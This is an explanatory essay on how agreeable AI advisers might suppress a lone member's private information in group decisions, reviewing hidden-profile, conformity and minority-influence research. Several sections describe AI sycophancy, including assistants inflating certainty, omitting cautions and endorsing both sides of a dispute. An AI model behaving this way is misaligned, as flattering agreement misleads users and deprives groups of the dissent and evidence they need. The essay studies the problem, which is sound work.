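# How agreeable AI advisers could suppress minority information in group and organisational decisions

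## The question and the terms it needs

Boards, hiring panels, juries and project teams make decisions together partly because their members know different things. This helps only if members share what they know and listen when someone disagrees, and social psychologists have spent decades studying why groups often do neither. Many members of such groups now also consult an AI assistant, a program such as ChatGPT or Claude that answers questions in conversation. These assistants tend to side with whoever is asking, a fault researchers call sycophancy. If each member talks privately with an assistant that agrees with them before the group meets, the group may become worse at using information that only one member has. It may instead become better at this, as a small example shows.

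Suppose a panel of five must choose between options A and B. All five have read the same file, which mildly favours B. The fifth member also knows something that is not in the file and that favours A strongly enough to make it the better choice overall. If the panel is hiring, for example, A and B are two candidates, and the fifth member once watched A rescue a project much like the one the new recruit will run. The evening before the meeting, each member describes the choice to an AI assistant and mentions which option they lean towards. Four lean towards B and the fifth leans towards A. Each assistant replies that the member's leaning is sound.

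The worry is that four people with a mild preference will arrive at a meeting with a firm one, each believing that an outside adviser has checked it, and that the fifth member will find it harder to disagree. But an assistant that agrees with everyone also agrees with the fifth member, who may then speak up when she would otherwise have stayed silent, outnumbered and half doubting herself. *Minority influence in organizations* (De Dreu and Beersma, 2001) lists self-esteem among the personal sources of speaking up in work groups. One evening's reassurance is much weaker than self-esteem, but it could plausibly also encourage her to speak.

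Much also depends on how important the fifth member thinks her own fact is. If she thinks it is minor and leans towards B like the others, the assistants confirm B five times and have no dissenter to encourage.

### Who knows what

The basic distinction, between shared and unshared information, comes from *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985). Shared information is what every member of a group knows before discussion, and unshared information is what only one member knows. Facts known to two or three members out of five fall in between, and Stasser and Titus left them aside for simplicity. In the example, the file is shared and the fifth member's memory of A is unshared. The labels describe what people knew before the discussion, so her fact still counts as unshared after she has told the whole group.

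Stasser and Titus illustrated the problem with a group of three people choosing between A and B, with seven points in favour of A and four in favour of B, all equally convincing. Every member knows all four points for B but only one of the points for A is common knowledge, and each member privately holds two of the remaining six. Each member therefore knows three points for A and four for B, and prefers B, although the group's combined information favours A by seven points to four. Researchers call this a hidden profile, because members can identify the best option only by pooling their private facts. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006), in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making*, contrast it with a manifest profile, in which shared and unshared facts favour the same option, and that option looks best both before and after the discussion.

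The panel of five is an easier case than a strict hidden profile, in which no single private fact is enough to prove the answer and every one of them is necessary. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) uses tasks of this strict kind to study groups of AI agents. The panel's fifth member has the whole file plus the decisive fact, so she can work out the answer alone. Her position is closer to what Stewart and Stasser (1998), in *The Sampling of Critical, Unshared Information in Decision-Making Groups*, call a fully informed minority. For the panel to reach the answer, she has to speak and the other four have to listen, and those are the two steps that an agreeable assistant seems most likely to affect.

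"Better" has a limited meaning here. For Stasser and Titus, the best option is the one that most of the group's combined information supports, and they noted that a fuller set of facts might favour a different option. In the example, A is the correct choice only given what the five know between them.

### When agreement counts as sycophancy

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophancy as excessive agreement with or flattery of the user. The term reached a wider public in April 2025, when OpenAI explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* why it had withdrawn a ChatGPT update that was "overly flattering or agreeable". Both descriptions require excess, so agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy.

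Four members asked whether B was a sound choice, and given the file they had, it was. The fifth, who had an extra fact, asked about A, and A was sound too. Five honest assistants could have given the same four endorsements of B and one of A, so this pattern alone does not establish whether the assistants were sycophantic.

Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, offer a test that helps here. They call a reply sycophantic only if it meets three conditions:

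1. The user has given a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a flattering self-description.
2. The reply shifts towards that cue.
3. The shift damages what they call epistemic integrity, for instance by loosening the reply's grip on the evidence, misstating how certain the matter is or leaving out relevant alternatives.

Warmth, politeness or agreement alone does not meet the test. A reply can fail it without containing a factual error.

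All five panel members gave a cue when they mentioned their leaning. If the assistant would have answered "B, narrowly" to anyone who described the same file, that answer is not sycophantic. It is sycophantic if the assistant changes "narrowly" to "clearly" because the user sounds sure, or if it drops an obvious caution, that colleagues may know things the file does not contain, because the user seems to want a clean answer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists both faults as forms of sycophancy, calling them certainty matching and omission. Omission is probably worse for a group, since the missing caution might have led one of the four to ask the other panel members what they knew.

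Treating every movement towards the user as flattery is an equally easy mistake to make. *BASIL* (2025), a paper on measuring sycophancy, argues that a prompt may contain valid evidence, in which case changing the answer may be a rational update. For example, the fifth member's assistant ought to move from B to A when she gives it her fact.

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes sycophantic agreement, where a model echoes a false claim, from genuine agreement, where the claim is true. It treats praise of the user as a separate behaviour that can accompany either. By that scheme, the fifth member received genuine agreement. Yet the assistant might have endorsed any leaning she brought to it, in which case she learned nothing about A from its support. In *The Agreement Trap*, Parra-Orlandoni (2025) describes an everyday example in which she put three options to an AI assistant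 and it emphatically agreed with each.

The cleanest way to expose such an assistant is to consult it from both sides of a disagreement. Moral sycophancy means telling both sides of a conflict that they are right. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, regard it as the clearest sign of excess, because nobody can favour both opponents without judging inconsistently. A choice between two job candidates is seldom a moral quarrel, but the same test applies. A tester can give the assistant the file and the fifth member's fact twice, once as a user who favours A and once as a user who favours B. If it endorses the user's preferred candidate both times, its answer depends on the user and not on the evidence.

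### Minority, dissent and consensus

In this literature, a minority is the member or members whose opinion differs from that of most of the group, whatever their sex, age or origin. De Dreu and Beersma define minority dissent as publicly advocating and pursuing ideas or policies that challenge the majority's position. The fifth member is therefore already a minority of one on the evening before the meeting, but not yet a dissenter. De Dreu and Beersma also distinguish dissent, which openly challenges the majority and need not be constructive, from "voice", which means expressing views and looking for better ways to do the task. Researchers call dissent "authentic" when the person who objects holds the view. A devil's advocate argues against the favoured option because someone has assigned the job.

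Holding a minority opinion is different from holding a private fact, although the example was designed so that the two coincide. In real groups, one member may disagree with everyone else based on a file they have all read, while another may withhold a decisive fact and go along with the rest.

Electropedia's *consensus* (2013), an entry in an online technical vocabulary, gives an official definition written for people who negotiate technical standards. It defines consensus as general agreement in which no important party keeps up its opposition on matters of substance, reached through a process that tries to take all views into account. It adds that consensus need not mean unanimity. If the fifth member keeps quiet, the panel meets only half of this definition, because nobody opposes B but nobody has taken her view into account. The other four cannot tell her silence from agreement, and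 they may well read it as a good sign because, as De Dreu and Beersma explain, people treat consensus as a cue that a position is correct.

### Three ways to lose a correct view

A correct minority view can fail to shape a decision because nobody voices it, because someone voices it but the others do not consider it, or because the others consider it and reject it.

The fifth member may stay silent because she forgets her fact, assumes that everyone knows it or thinks it too minor to mention. She may also fear the reaction. This fear is more likely in a group with little psychological safety, which is the belief among members that they can speak up without punishment or humiliation. Macmillan Learning's *Mitt Romney and the Social Psychology of Dissent* describes how Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, kept quiet about his misgivings over the Bay of Pigs invasion and later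 reproached himself "for having kept so silent during those crucial discussions".

A group can hear a view and still fail to weigh it. In *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010) distinguish two ways this can happen. Members may use the meeting to negotiate their preferences, so that they count the fifth member's remark as one vote for A when they should treat it as a reason. Or each member may judge the remark unevenly, because people accept a fact that fits their leaning without much checking and look harder for flaws in one that contradicts it. They can do this even without wanting to protect their own opinion. A fair test of whether the panel has weighed the fact is whether it moves the other four about as far as it would have if they had heard it before forming any leaning.

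Overruling is harder to judge, because a group that hears a dissenter out and disagrees has not obviously failed. The four may accept that the fact is true and important but still choose B because they outvote the dissenter, because the person in charge wants B, or because they honestly think other things matter more. Choosing B is a mistake in the example only because we are told that the fact tips the balance, which is not a given in a real panel.

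The distinction matters because an assistant's encouragement could lead the fifth member to voice her dissent, but could also strengthen the other four members' existing leanings. They will judge whatever she says against those leanings, so she might state her view more often while the group gives it less weight. A researcher who recorded only who spoke would see an improvement, and one who recorded only the final choice might see no change.

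### Where the AI sits

In the example, each member has a private AI assistant, whose messages only that member sees. Nobody in the meeting can therefore notice that the assistants endorsed both options the night before.

A shared assistant works in front of the whole group. Microsoft sells one called Facilitator for its Teams meeting software. It shows a countdown timer, warns participants when the meeting overruns, and posts updates in the chat and notes that everyone in the meeting except external participants can see. Shared assistants can also do more than keep time. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) sorts the roles designers have given AI in group discussion into moderation, facilitation, mediation and debating. A shared assistant cannot quietly tell each person something different, but it can still favour the majority's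 view or leave the fifth member's fact out of its notes.

AI agents can also replace a group's human members. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, each agent receives the shared facts and one private fact, and the agents then discuss the choice. There is no human dissenter to discourage or embolden, and the term "sycophancy" fits only loosely because an agent might defer to another agent rather than to a user.

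A private assistant may also advise the group's leader. TechTarget's *AI sycophancy*, an article for managers, describes how an agreeable chatbot can take a chief executive's initial preference, supply arguments for it, smooth out the inconsistencies and return it as a polished recommendation. This case needs separate treatment because a leader's preference carries more weight than another member's, and because people who know an unwelcome fact may have to raise it with someone who can overrule them.

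These positions overlap in practice. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Teams Is Getting 5 Major AI Upgrades in 2026* reported plans for meeting agents that participants could use either as a group or privately. What a private assistant writes can also reach the group. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes four patterns: a member relays AI-written content to the group, a member discloses only chosen parts of it, the AI rewords a member's message before the others see it, or the AI itself carries communication between participants. Selective disclosure is the main concern for the panel of five, because any of the four who favour B could read out the sentence in which the assistant called B sound and leave out any caution that followed.

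## Why groups talk about what everyone already knows

In the three-person illustration, everyone prefers B although the pooled facts favour A. The illustration doesn't show whether real groups would choose A after talking. Stasser and Titus tested this with students at Miami University. Each group of four acted as a political caucus and had to agree on the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president.

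### The caucus experiment

Sixteen facts described each candidate, from hobbies and grades to positions on dormitory visiting hours and local drinking rules. Other students had rated the facts beforehand, which allowed the experimenters to give Candidate A eight good points and Candidates B and C only four each. All three had four faults. In some groups every member read all of this. In others each member read ten facts per candidate, and the most misleading version of these sheets looked like this:

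| Candidate | Full profile | What one member read |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 positive, 4 neutral, 4 negative | 2 positive, 4 neutral, 4 negative |
| B | 4 positive, 8 neutral, 4 negative | 4 positive, 5 neutral, 1 negative |
| C | 4 positive, 8 neutral, 4 negative | 1 positive, 8 neutral, 1 negative |

Every sheet listed A's four faults and all of B's good points. A's good points and B's faults were divided among the members, so each member alone knew two of A's good points and one of B's faults. A group could rebuild the full profiles by pooling the facts from its four sheets. The experimenters warned all participants that their colleagues might know things they did not. Members read their sheets, privately noted a preference, handed the sheets back and then talked from memory until they agreed.

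Of the 18 groups whose members had read everything, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups whose members had each read only some of the facts. A was not an obvious choice even for the fully informed students, but discussion helped them, and individual support for A rose from 67% to 85%. In the groups that had the sheets shown above, support for A fell from 25% to 20% during the discussion, while support for B rose from 61% to 75%.

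Stasser and Titus had expected disagreement to rescue some groups. They therefore wrote another set of sheets, which hid A's merits just as well but inclined half the group towards B and the other half towards C. These groups chose A 12% of the time, against 24% for the groups inclined towards B alone, a gap small enough to be chance. (Dissent did better as a remedy in later work by Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*.)

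Seven groups with divided facts chose A, and each had at least two members who favoured A from the start. No group with only one such member chose A. But those lone supporters had no more evidence than their colleagues, so they were worse placed than the fifth member of the hiring panel, who holds the one fact that settles the matter.

### The arithmetic of who mentions what

Part of the explanation needs no psychology beyond imperfect memory and limited time. Suppose that each member who holds a fact mentions it with probability *p*, whatever the others do. One holder then fails to mention it with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* holders fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that the group hears the fact at least once is therefore

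1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose each member of a group of five has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know (*p* = 0.3). A fact that all five know goes unmentioned only if all five fail to mention it, which has a probability of 0.7^5, or about 17%, so it comes up 83% of the time. A fact that only one member knows comes up 30% of the time. This imbalance arises even if nobody dislikes new information or wants to suppress it. It grows with the size of the group. With eight members, the shared fact comes up 94% of the time and the private one still only 30%. The gap narrows when people mention nearly everything they know. At *p* = 0.9, the private fact comes up 90% of the time and the fact shared by all five almost always does.

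The same formula applies to the three-person illustration, where all four points for B are shared and six of the seven points for A are private. With *p* at 0.3, a shared point comes up 66% of the time. On average the group hears 2.6 points for B (four times 0.66) and 2.5 for A (0.66 for the shared point, plus six times 0.3). An observer who knew nothing else would think the options evenly matched, although there are seven points for A and only four for B.

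But a member of that group already knew all the points for B, so every new point she hears favours A. Her colleagues hold four private points that she lacks. If each has a 30% chance of being mentioned, she has a 24% chance of hearing none of them and staying with B, a 41% chance of hearing exactly one, which brings her to a tie, and a 35% chance of hearing two or more, which should move her to A. Selective mention can keep her from reaching the right answer, but it cannot push her further towards B if she counts the points fairly.

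In the caucus experiment, too, any private fact about B's faults or A's merits should have counted in A's favour, yet support moved the other way. The number of people who held each fact cannot explain this alone, and Stasser and Titus's model already included another possible explanation. They proposed that people more easily remember facts that support their current preference, and that they feel expected to argue for the option they favour. In the formula, *p* is then lower for an unwelcome fact than for a welcome one, even among the few who hold it.

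Members' recall after the discussion fits this account. In the groups with divided facts, members recalled more of the winning candidate's good points after the discussion than before it, although most of them had already read those points. Their recall of the winner's faults, which colleagues could have told them about, did not reliably improve.

In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), three-person groups decided which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. All three members received the same half of the information, and the experimenters divided the other half evenly among them as private information. The groups talked more about what they all knew, but only the amount of private information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

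### Judgments formed before the meeting

A shared fact also has an advantage even if nobody mentions it, because it has already influenced everyone before the group meets.

Gigone and Hastie (1993), in *The Common Knowledge Effect*, had groups of three read short descriptions of students and estimate each student's grade in a course, first alone and then together. Information that all three members held influenced the group's estimate more than information that only one held, which the researchers call the common knowledge effect. When they controlled for the members' individual estimates, the number of members who held a piece of information no longer had an effect. Widely held information had more influence because it had shaped more of the individual estimates before the discussion began.

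A simple averaging rule would produce the same pattern. Suppose a fact raises the estimate of anyone who knows it by six points. In a group of three, the average rises by six if everyone knows the fact, but by two if only one member does. In a group of five, a fact known to one member would count a fifth as much as if everyone knew it. This could happen without any discussion of the fact, and the members might well believe they had weighed everything. Members of Gigone and Hastie's groups were unaware of the effect, and their joint judgments were no more accurate than the average of their individual ones.

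The caucus groups had to choose between candidates, so they could not average their members' preferences, but they behaved much as if they had taken a vote. In 31 of the 56 groups that reached a decision, at least three of the four members favoured the same candidate at the start, and 30 of those groups chose that candidate. In another 16 groups, two members favoured the same candidate and the other two each preferred someone else. The pair's candidate won in 13 of those groups.

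This seems to conflict with Winquist and Larson, who found that discussing private facts did affect the result. The tasks differed, and estimates of a grade are easier to average than choices between two professors. It may also be that groups benefit from private facts when they discuss them at length, but that most discuss them too little for the benefit to show. If so, getting members to disclose more should help, though how much depends on what the others do with the facts they hear.

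### When members have heard everything

In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) replaced live discussion with a written record of an invented one. Each participant received partial information about candidates for a job, then read the record. It contained every fact and no group decision, so neither poor sharing nor pressure to agree could explain a wrong answer. Most participants whose first set of facts was misleading still failed to pick the best candidate.

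The participants also rated the facts for importance and accuracy. They rated facts that supported their initial preference higher than facts that contradicted it, and this difference accounted for their tendency to keep their first choice. Researchers call this tendency the individual preference effect because it occurs when a person reads the facts alone.

Faulmüller and colleagues noticed two features of the invented discussion that might have helped mislead people. Whenever someone mentioned a shared fact, the other speakers confirmed it, which may have made it sound more reliable. The important facts were also scattered through ordinary conversation. So the researchers reran the test in two ways.

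Their first experiment separated a person's own leaning from what the other speakers confirmed. Some participants received facts that favoured Candidate C, while the facts confirmed in the written discussion favoured B and the complete information favoured A. Of these participants, 58% stayed with C, 23% chose A and 19% chose B, although they should have moved to B if confirmation had determined their choices. Among participants who began with B and saw their own facts confirmed, 58% also kept their first choice.

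The second experiment replaced the conversation with plain lists. The participants were students choosing a professor, and the experimenters told them that one candidate was clearly the best and offered cinema vouchers for finding the right one. The conditions differed in what people read and when they chose:

| What participants did | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Read one misleading list, stated a preference, then read the other two lists | 25% of 16 individuals |
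| Read the same three lists together, with no preliminary choice | 78% of 18 individuals |
| Read a single list of all the facts | 87% of 15 individuals |
| Read one list each, stated a preference, then discussed in threes | 7% of 15 groups |

The important comparison is between the first two rows, where everyone had the same three lists in front of them before making their final decision. Having to make an early choice after the first list cut the success rate from 78% to 25%. The samples were small, and the wording may have added to the difference. The experimenters called the first list "your information" only for people who had to choose early, and people tend to rate information higher when they regard it as their own. But the label alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 53 percentage points.

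These figures also show roughly how much of the failure comes from individual judgment and how much from group discussion. Suppose the members of a three-person group share all their information, and each then has the same 25% chance of finding the right answer that individuals had. If the majority decides, the group succeeds when at least two members are right, which has a probability of 3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³, or about 16%. If one member who has found the answer can always convince the other two, the group fails only when all three are wrong, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%. Faulmüller and colleagues compared both figures with the 7% that real groups achieved. The gap between 7% and 16% is small enough to be due to chance, whereas groups that always recognised a correct answer would have done far better.

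Even the better of these imaginary groups fails 42% of the time, although its members share every fact. This seriously limits remedies that aim only to get members to share more information. Greitemeyer and colleagues (2006), for example, had group members argue for assigned options, and the groups shared more information but did not make better decisions. Facts help a group less when they come up after members have made up their minds.

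### Hearing where the others stand

Many meetings begin with each person saying which option they prefer, which seems an efficient way to find out how much there is to discuss. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, in *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions* (2010), tested how this affects the discussion that follows.

In three of their four experiments, participants worked alone with written material about job candidates. Some received invented reports of what their fellow group members preferred, and some did not. All participants then received the information that the other members held. Those who had learned the others' preferences were less likely to identify the best candidate because they had paid less attention to the facts. Jarrett (2010), in *Don't start group discussions by sharing initial preferences*, reports that a memory test also suggested that they had paid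 less attention.

In the last experiment, 180 students in 60 groups of three held real discussions about a hidden profile of three job candidates. Groups that began by exchanging preferences reached the best decision far less often than groups that did not, and their members again paid less attention to the relevant information. Mojzisch told Jarrett that 90% of group discussions begin with such an exchange. If his estimate is roughly right, most group discussions begin in the way that led to worse decisions in the experiment.

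This cause differs from the individual preference effect, although the two can easily work together. Someone influenced by her own preference finds fault with a contrary fact, whereas someone who has just heard that her colleagues agree may hardly take it in, perhaps because the decision seems already made. On the panel of five, an opening round would reveal four votes for B and one for A. The fifth member would then have to present her evidence to people with less reason to listen.

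### Credit for saying what others know

Wittenbaum, Hubbell and Zuckerman, in *Mutual Enhancement* (1999), proposed that group members think better of a colleague who mentions something they already know. Listeners can recognise a shared fact as correct and relevant, which reflects well on the speaker and also on the listeners, who evidently knew something worth mentioning. A fact that only one member knows earns no such recognition, because nobody else can vouch for it.

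Three experiments supported the idea. In the first, evaluations were more favourable when partners exchanged the same pieces of information. The second found that neither liking a partner nor seeming to share the partner's opinions explained the effect. People therefore have an incentive to repeat what is safe. The sampling formula covers only whether a fact comes up, but groups also return to shared facts more often than unshared ones after someone has mentioned them. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* reports that people also fail to correct for repetition, so a single fact can feel like more than one when three colleagues mention it in turn.

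In hidden profile experiments, the facts everyone knows are mostly also the facts that support everyone's first choice, so it is hard to tell whether groups favour information because it is shared or because it is welcome. Mojzisch, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2014), in *The Consistency Principle in Interpersonal Communication*, built on the idea of mutual enhancement but emphasised preferences, arguing that members think better of a colleague whose information confirms what they already prefer. Faulmüller and colleagues similarly suspect that groups often appear to favour shared information when they are favouring agreeable information, though they accept that sharedness has some effect of its own.

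Which account is right makes little difference to the fifth member of the panel, because her fact is both unfamiliar to the others and unwelcome. It would matter to a member with private information in favour of B, who would get credit for sharing it if the listeners reward agreement but not if they reward familiarity.

### How large the effects are

Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 hidden profile studies. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a later study of groups doing this kind of task, reports their main result, that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when all members had all the information. The difference in the original caucus experiment was smaller, a factor of between four and five. Larger groups also typically spent a larger share of the discussion on shared information, as the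 sampling formula predicts.

*Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) pooled 72 studies of 4,795 groups, including both work teams and groups formed for experiments. It expressed most results as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Sharing information correlated with team performance at .42, corrected for measurement error. The correlation was higher for discussing facts that only one member had known (.50) than for communicating openly in general (.32). Team cohesion, however, correlated more strongly with general openness (.31) than with sharing those private facts (.11). A team can therefore talk a great deal, and feel closer for it, without discussing its most useful knowledge.

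The tendency to talk about shared facts was larger still. Across 23 sets of results from hidden profile tasks, its correlation was .69. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch put the difference in discussion time between shared and unshared facts at 1.38 standard deviations, which is large by psychology's usual standards. The correlation was highest, at .86, when the task had no demonstrably correct answer and the group had to rely on judgment, as boards and hiring panels do in most of their decisions. That figure comes from only four sets of results.

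They also found that team members shared more information when the members resembled one another (.22) and when more of them could have reached the right answer alone (.52). Teams whose members know different things exchanged less information, although they have the most to gain from exchanging it.

The correlations with performance do not prove that sharing improves decisions, because a team's ability may lead it both to share more and to decide better. The correlations also depend on how researchers measured performance. When someone rated the team, the correlation was .51, but when researchers used objective measures such as profitability or a score in a simulation, it was .21. The experiments that assigned facts at random are better evidence of cause, but they also have a weakness.

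### Whether real groups are like this

In the caucus study, the experimenters gave each member exactly two of A's merits and showed everyone A's faults. Outside the laboratory, people learn things through their work. They often have some idea who knows what, and they can look things up or postpone the decision. Private facts may also support the same choice as shared ones, in which case a group that ignores them will still choose correctly. Experiments with hidden profiles can therefore show how groups fail when private facts would reverse the choice that shared facts suggest, but they cannot show how often this happens. The 18% success rate in the caucus study should not be read as an estimate for real committees.

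Dealing out the facts artificially lets researchers know which candidate is best and what each panel member could have said but did not. In a real hiring decision, nobody knows either for certain. Sharing information also seems to matter in ordinary decisions, though somewhat less. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found a correlation between information sharing and performance of .53 for hidden profile tasks with a demonstrable answer, and correlations of .36 and .37 for tasks with no hidden profile.

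Another objection is that people in real organisations may withhold facts on purpose. The explanations so far assume that members want the group to choose well and fall short through forgetfulness, bias or inattention. But a manager who wants her own candidate appointed has no reason to volunteer the candidate's poor reference, and a colleague competing for promotion may save what he knows until sharing it would help him more. Citing Wittenbaum, Hollingshead and Botero (2004) among others, Faulmüller and colleagues acknowledge that everyday groups combine a common interest in good decisions with private interests of this kind.

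If people withhold information deliberately, groups would need a different remedy. Better notes or a longer meeting may help someone who forgot a fact, but they do little when someone is hiding it. Some of what looks like bias would also be strategy, and a sensible one for the person using it.

The laboratory results are still worrying, because the students in these experiments had little to gain from concealment and failed anyway, even though some studies offered prizes for the right answer. Competition seems likely to add to the problem. Faulmüller and colleagues cite an experiment by Toma and Butera (2009) in which competing members were more reluctant to abandon their first preferences than cooperating members.

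Concealment also affects private facts the most. If each member of the group of five who would have mentioned a fact now chooses to keep quiet half the time, the chance that any one holder mentions it drops from 30% to 15%. A private fact then comes up half as often as before. A shared fact still comes up 56% of the time, down from 83%, because it goes unmentioned only if all five members stay silent.

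## How a lone dissenter changes a group's thinking

A member who knows an unwelcome fact has to contradict her colleagues before the group can use it. In the 1950s, the social psychologist Solomon Asch measured how hard people find this, using a question that anyone with normal eyesight could answer.

### Pressure on the person who disagrees

Asch showed students a line and asked which of three other lines matched it in length. Students who answered alone made almost no mistakes. In the main experiment, each student answered after several people who were secretly working for Asch, and on some trials these confederates all chose the same obviously wrong line. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, report that Asch's 123 students gave the wrong answer on 36.8% of those trials. The result has held up well. A pooled analysis of 44 close replications found an average of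 25%, and Franzen and Mader found 33% when they repeated the experiment at the University of Bern.

Most of the answers in Asch's conformity experiments were correct, although people usually cite the experiments as proof that we follow the crowd. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, an article on how psychologists present human nature, puts the share of independent answers at about 68%. About three quarters of the students gave in to the group at least once, but some never did.

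Asch's students conformed far more when they faced the majority alone. According to *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities* (Latane and Wolf, 1981), one or two confederates had little effect, three had a large effect, and adding more made no further difference, even when there were 16. *Rethinking conformity and imitation* reports that students went along with a unanimous majority about a third of the time, but only 5% of the time when the majority was above 80% but not unanimous. In groups as small as Asch's, that means the student had a single ally. The ally cannot have reduced conformity merely by making the majority smaller, since a majority of four drew as much conformity as one of 16.

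A dissenter can help others speak up even when the dissenter is wrong. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth, who has studied dissent for decades, explains in the Behavioral Scientist article *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that a majority gets its power from being unanimous, so anyone who challenges it frees others to disagree.

The fifth member of the hiring panel has no ally in the room. Whether a private AI assistant could serve as one is a separate question. In one respect she is worse off than Asch's students, who could see the lines they were judging. Her colleagues never saw what she saw, and she may wonder whether she has made too much of it.

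Higher stakes may not help her either. Paying people for correct answers reduced the error rate in Franzen and Mader's experiment from 33% to 25%. But they also describe an earlier experiment, with 90 participants, in which a cash prize roughly halved conformity on an easy task and increased it on a difficult one. People who badly want to be right may rely more on others when they are unsure, and choosing between two good candidates is difficult.

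People also conform on matters of opinion. Franzen and Mader found a conformity rate of 38% when they replaced the lines with political questions. Latané and a colleague asked 1,008 people at Ohio State University to sign "yes" or "no" to questions about local newspapers, on sheets where the earlier signatures were sometimes all in one column. About half the respondents would have chosen that column without seeing the signatures, but 68% chose it after seeing them, so the signatures swayed 18 of every 50 people who would otherwise have disagreed, or 36%. A single signature swayed 20%.

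Personality explains little of people's resistance to the group. Franzen and Mader found no convincing link between resistance and self-esteem, and of the traits they measured, only openness to experience seemed to matter. The self-esteem result is weak evidence against the idea that general reassurance will make the fifth member speak up, though confidence in a particular judgment may work differently from self-esteem.

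### How a minority moves a majority

Asch's confederates followed a script, so his experiments could not show how a dissenter affects the rest of the group. In 1969 Serge Moscovici, working in France with Lage and Naffrechoux, reversed the design by making the confederates the minority.

*Minority Influence* (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which groups of six named the colour of a series of slides, all of them blue and differing only in brightness. A colour test had first established that everyone had normal vision. Two of the six were confederates, who called every slide green in some groups, and in others called two thirds of them green and the rest blue. The four real participants answered "green" 8.42% of the time when the confederates were consistent and 1.25% of the time when they were not. People who answered without any confederates said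 "green" 0.25% of the time.

This is a small effect next to Asch's, but the slides really were blue and the minority had neither numbers nor authority. Moscovici argued that a minority that never wavers shows it has a clear view and will not compromise. The others first assume it is wrong, but if it persists, they begin to wonder what it can see and look at the slide again. When people disagree with a majority, he thought, they focus on why they differ from everyone else and may give way in public without examining the slide more closely.

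If this is right, a minority should change what people privately think more than what they say. After the slides, each participant took a seemingly unrelated test alone, naming colours that ranged from blue to green. Those who had heard the consistent minority called more of the borderline colours green. The shift was larger among people who had never answered "green" in front of the group.

Moscovici and Personnaz (1980), in *Studies in Social Influence*, conceded that people who had just heard "green" many times in this test might have said it because the word came readily to mind. They therefore asked 46 students what colour they saw on a white screen after a slide disappeared. The students did not know that a blue slide leaves a yellow-orange afterimage and a green one leaves a red-purple afterimage. Their reports shifted towards red-purple after they heard a confederate who supposedly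 belonged to a small minority call the blue slides green, and the shift was clearest once she had left the room. Their reports did not shift when she supposedly belonged to the majority. It would be remarkable if a stranger's opinion could alter an afterimage, and Moscovici and Personnaz themselves called the phenomenon "more suggestive than it is firmly established", so the result should be given little weight.

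In a 1976 study, Moscovici and Lage compared minority and majority influence directly by setting either two confederates against four participants or four confederates against two participants. Butera and colleagues report that participants answered "green" 10% of the time with a consistent minority and 40% with a consistent majority. When the confederates wavered, the figures fell to about 1% and 12%. Consistency evidently helps majorities as well, at least in changing what people say aloud. Only the consistent minority changed how participants named colours afterwards.

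Latané and Wolf doubted that majority and minority influence need separate explanations. In their account, a group's influence depends on its members' strength, closeness and number, with each additional person adding less than the one before. In one set of conformity data, influence grew roughly as the square root of the number of people, which would give four people twice the influence of one. On this view, a lone dissenter in a group of five influences the other four in the same way as they influence her, but less strongly.

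Both theories imply that a minority changes few votes during a meeting. Wood and others' 1994 pooled analysis of 97 experiments supports this. *Self-definition, defensive processing, and influence* (Wood, Pool and colleagues, 1996) summarises the analysis's most striking result, which is that people seem to want to align themselves with majorities and set themselves apart from minorities. People agreed with a minority less when asked about the point it had argued (a direct measure) than when asked about something related (an indirect measure). A panel's vote at the end of a meeting is a direct measure taken in public, so a colleague who is privately coming round to A may still raise his hand for B.

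The fifth member does have an advantage over the minorities in most of these experiments, because she knows something relevant that the others do not. Researchers usually define a minority as having no special competence or status, but if the others believe her, she is partly an expert.

How she argues should matter too. In a 1974 experiment, Nemeth and two colleagues had confederates call some slides green and others green-blue, depending on the slides' brightness. Participants thought these confederates were more confident than ones who said "green" every time, and followed them more often. A minority therefore has to show that it is following a principle, and simply repeating its position may not show this. Moscovici's colleague Gabriel Mugny found that minorities who held to their position but phrased it less absolutely generally won more public agreement than rigid ones. The fifth member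 would probably do better to return to what A did on that project and concede B's merits than to keep saying that she prefers A.

### Wider thinking from a wrong dissenter

So far, success for a minority has meant that others adopted its view. Nemeth proposed in 1986 that this definition misses most of a minority's value. Her theory is that facing a majority narrows people's thinking to the majority's position, while facing a minority leads them to think more widely and consider options that neither side has suggested. A minority should have this effect even when it is wrong.

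To test the theory's claim about originality, Nemeth and a colleague used Moscovici's blue slides. Participants heard either a majority or a minority wrongly call the slides green, then gave word associations for "blue" and "green". The researchers counted the associations and checked how common each was. "Sky" for "blue", for example, would presumably score as conventional. People who had heard the minority gave more associations, and less common ones, than people who had heard the majority or a control group. After their first association, people who had heard the majority gave more conventional answers than the control group.

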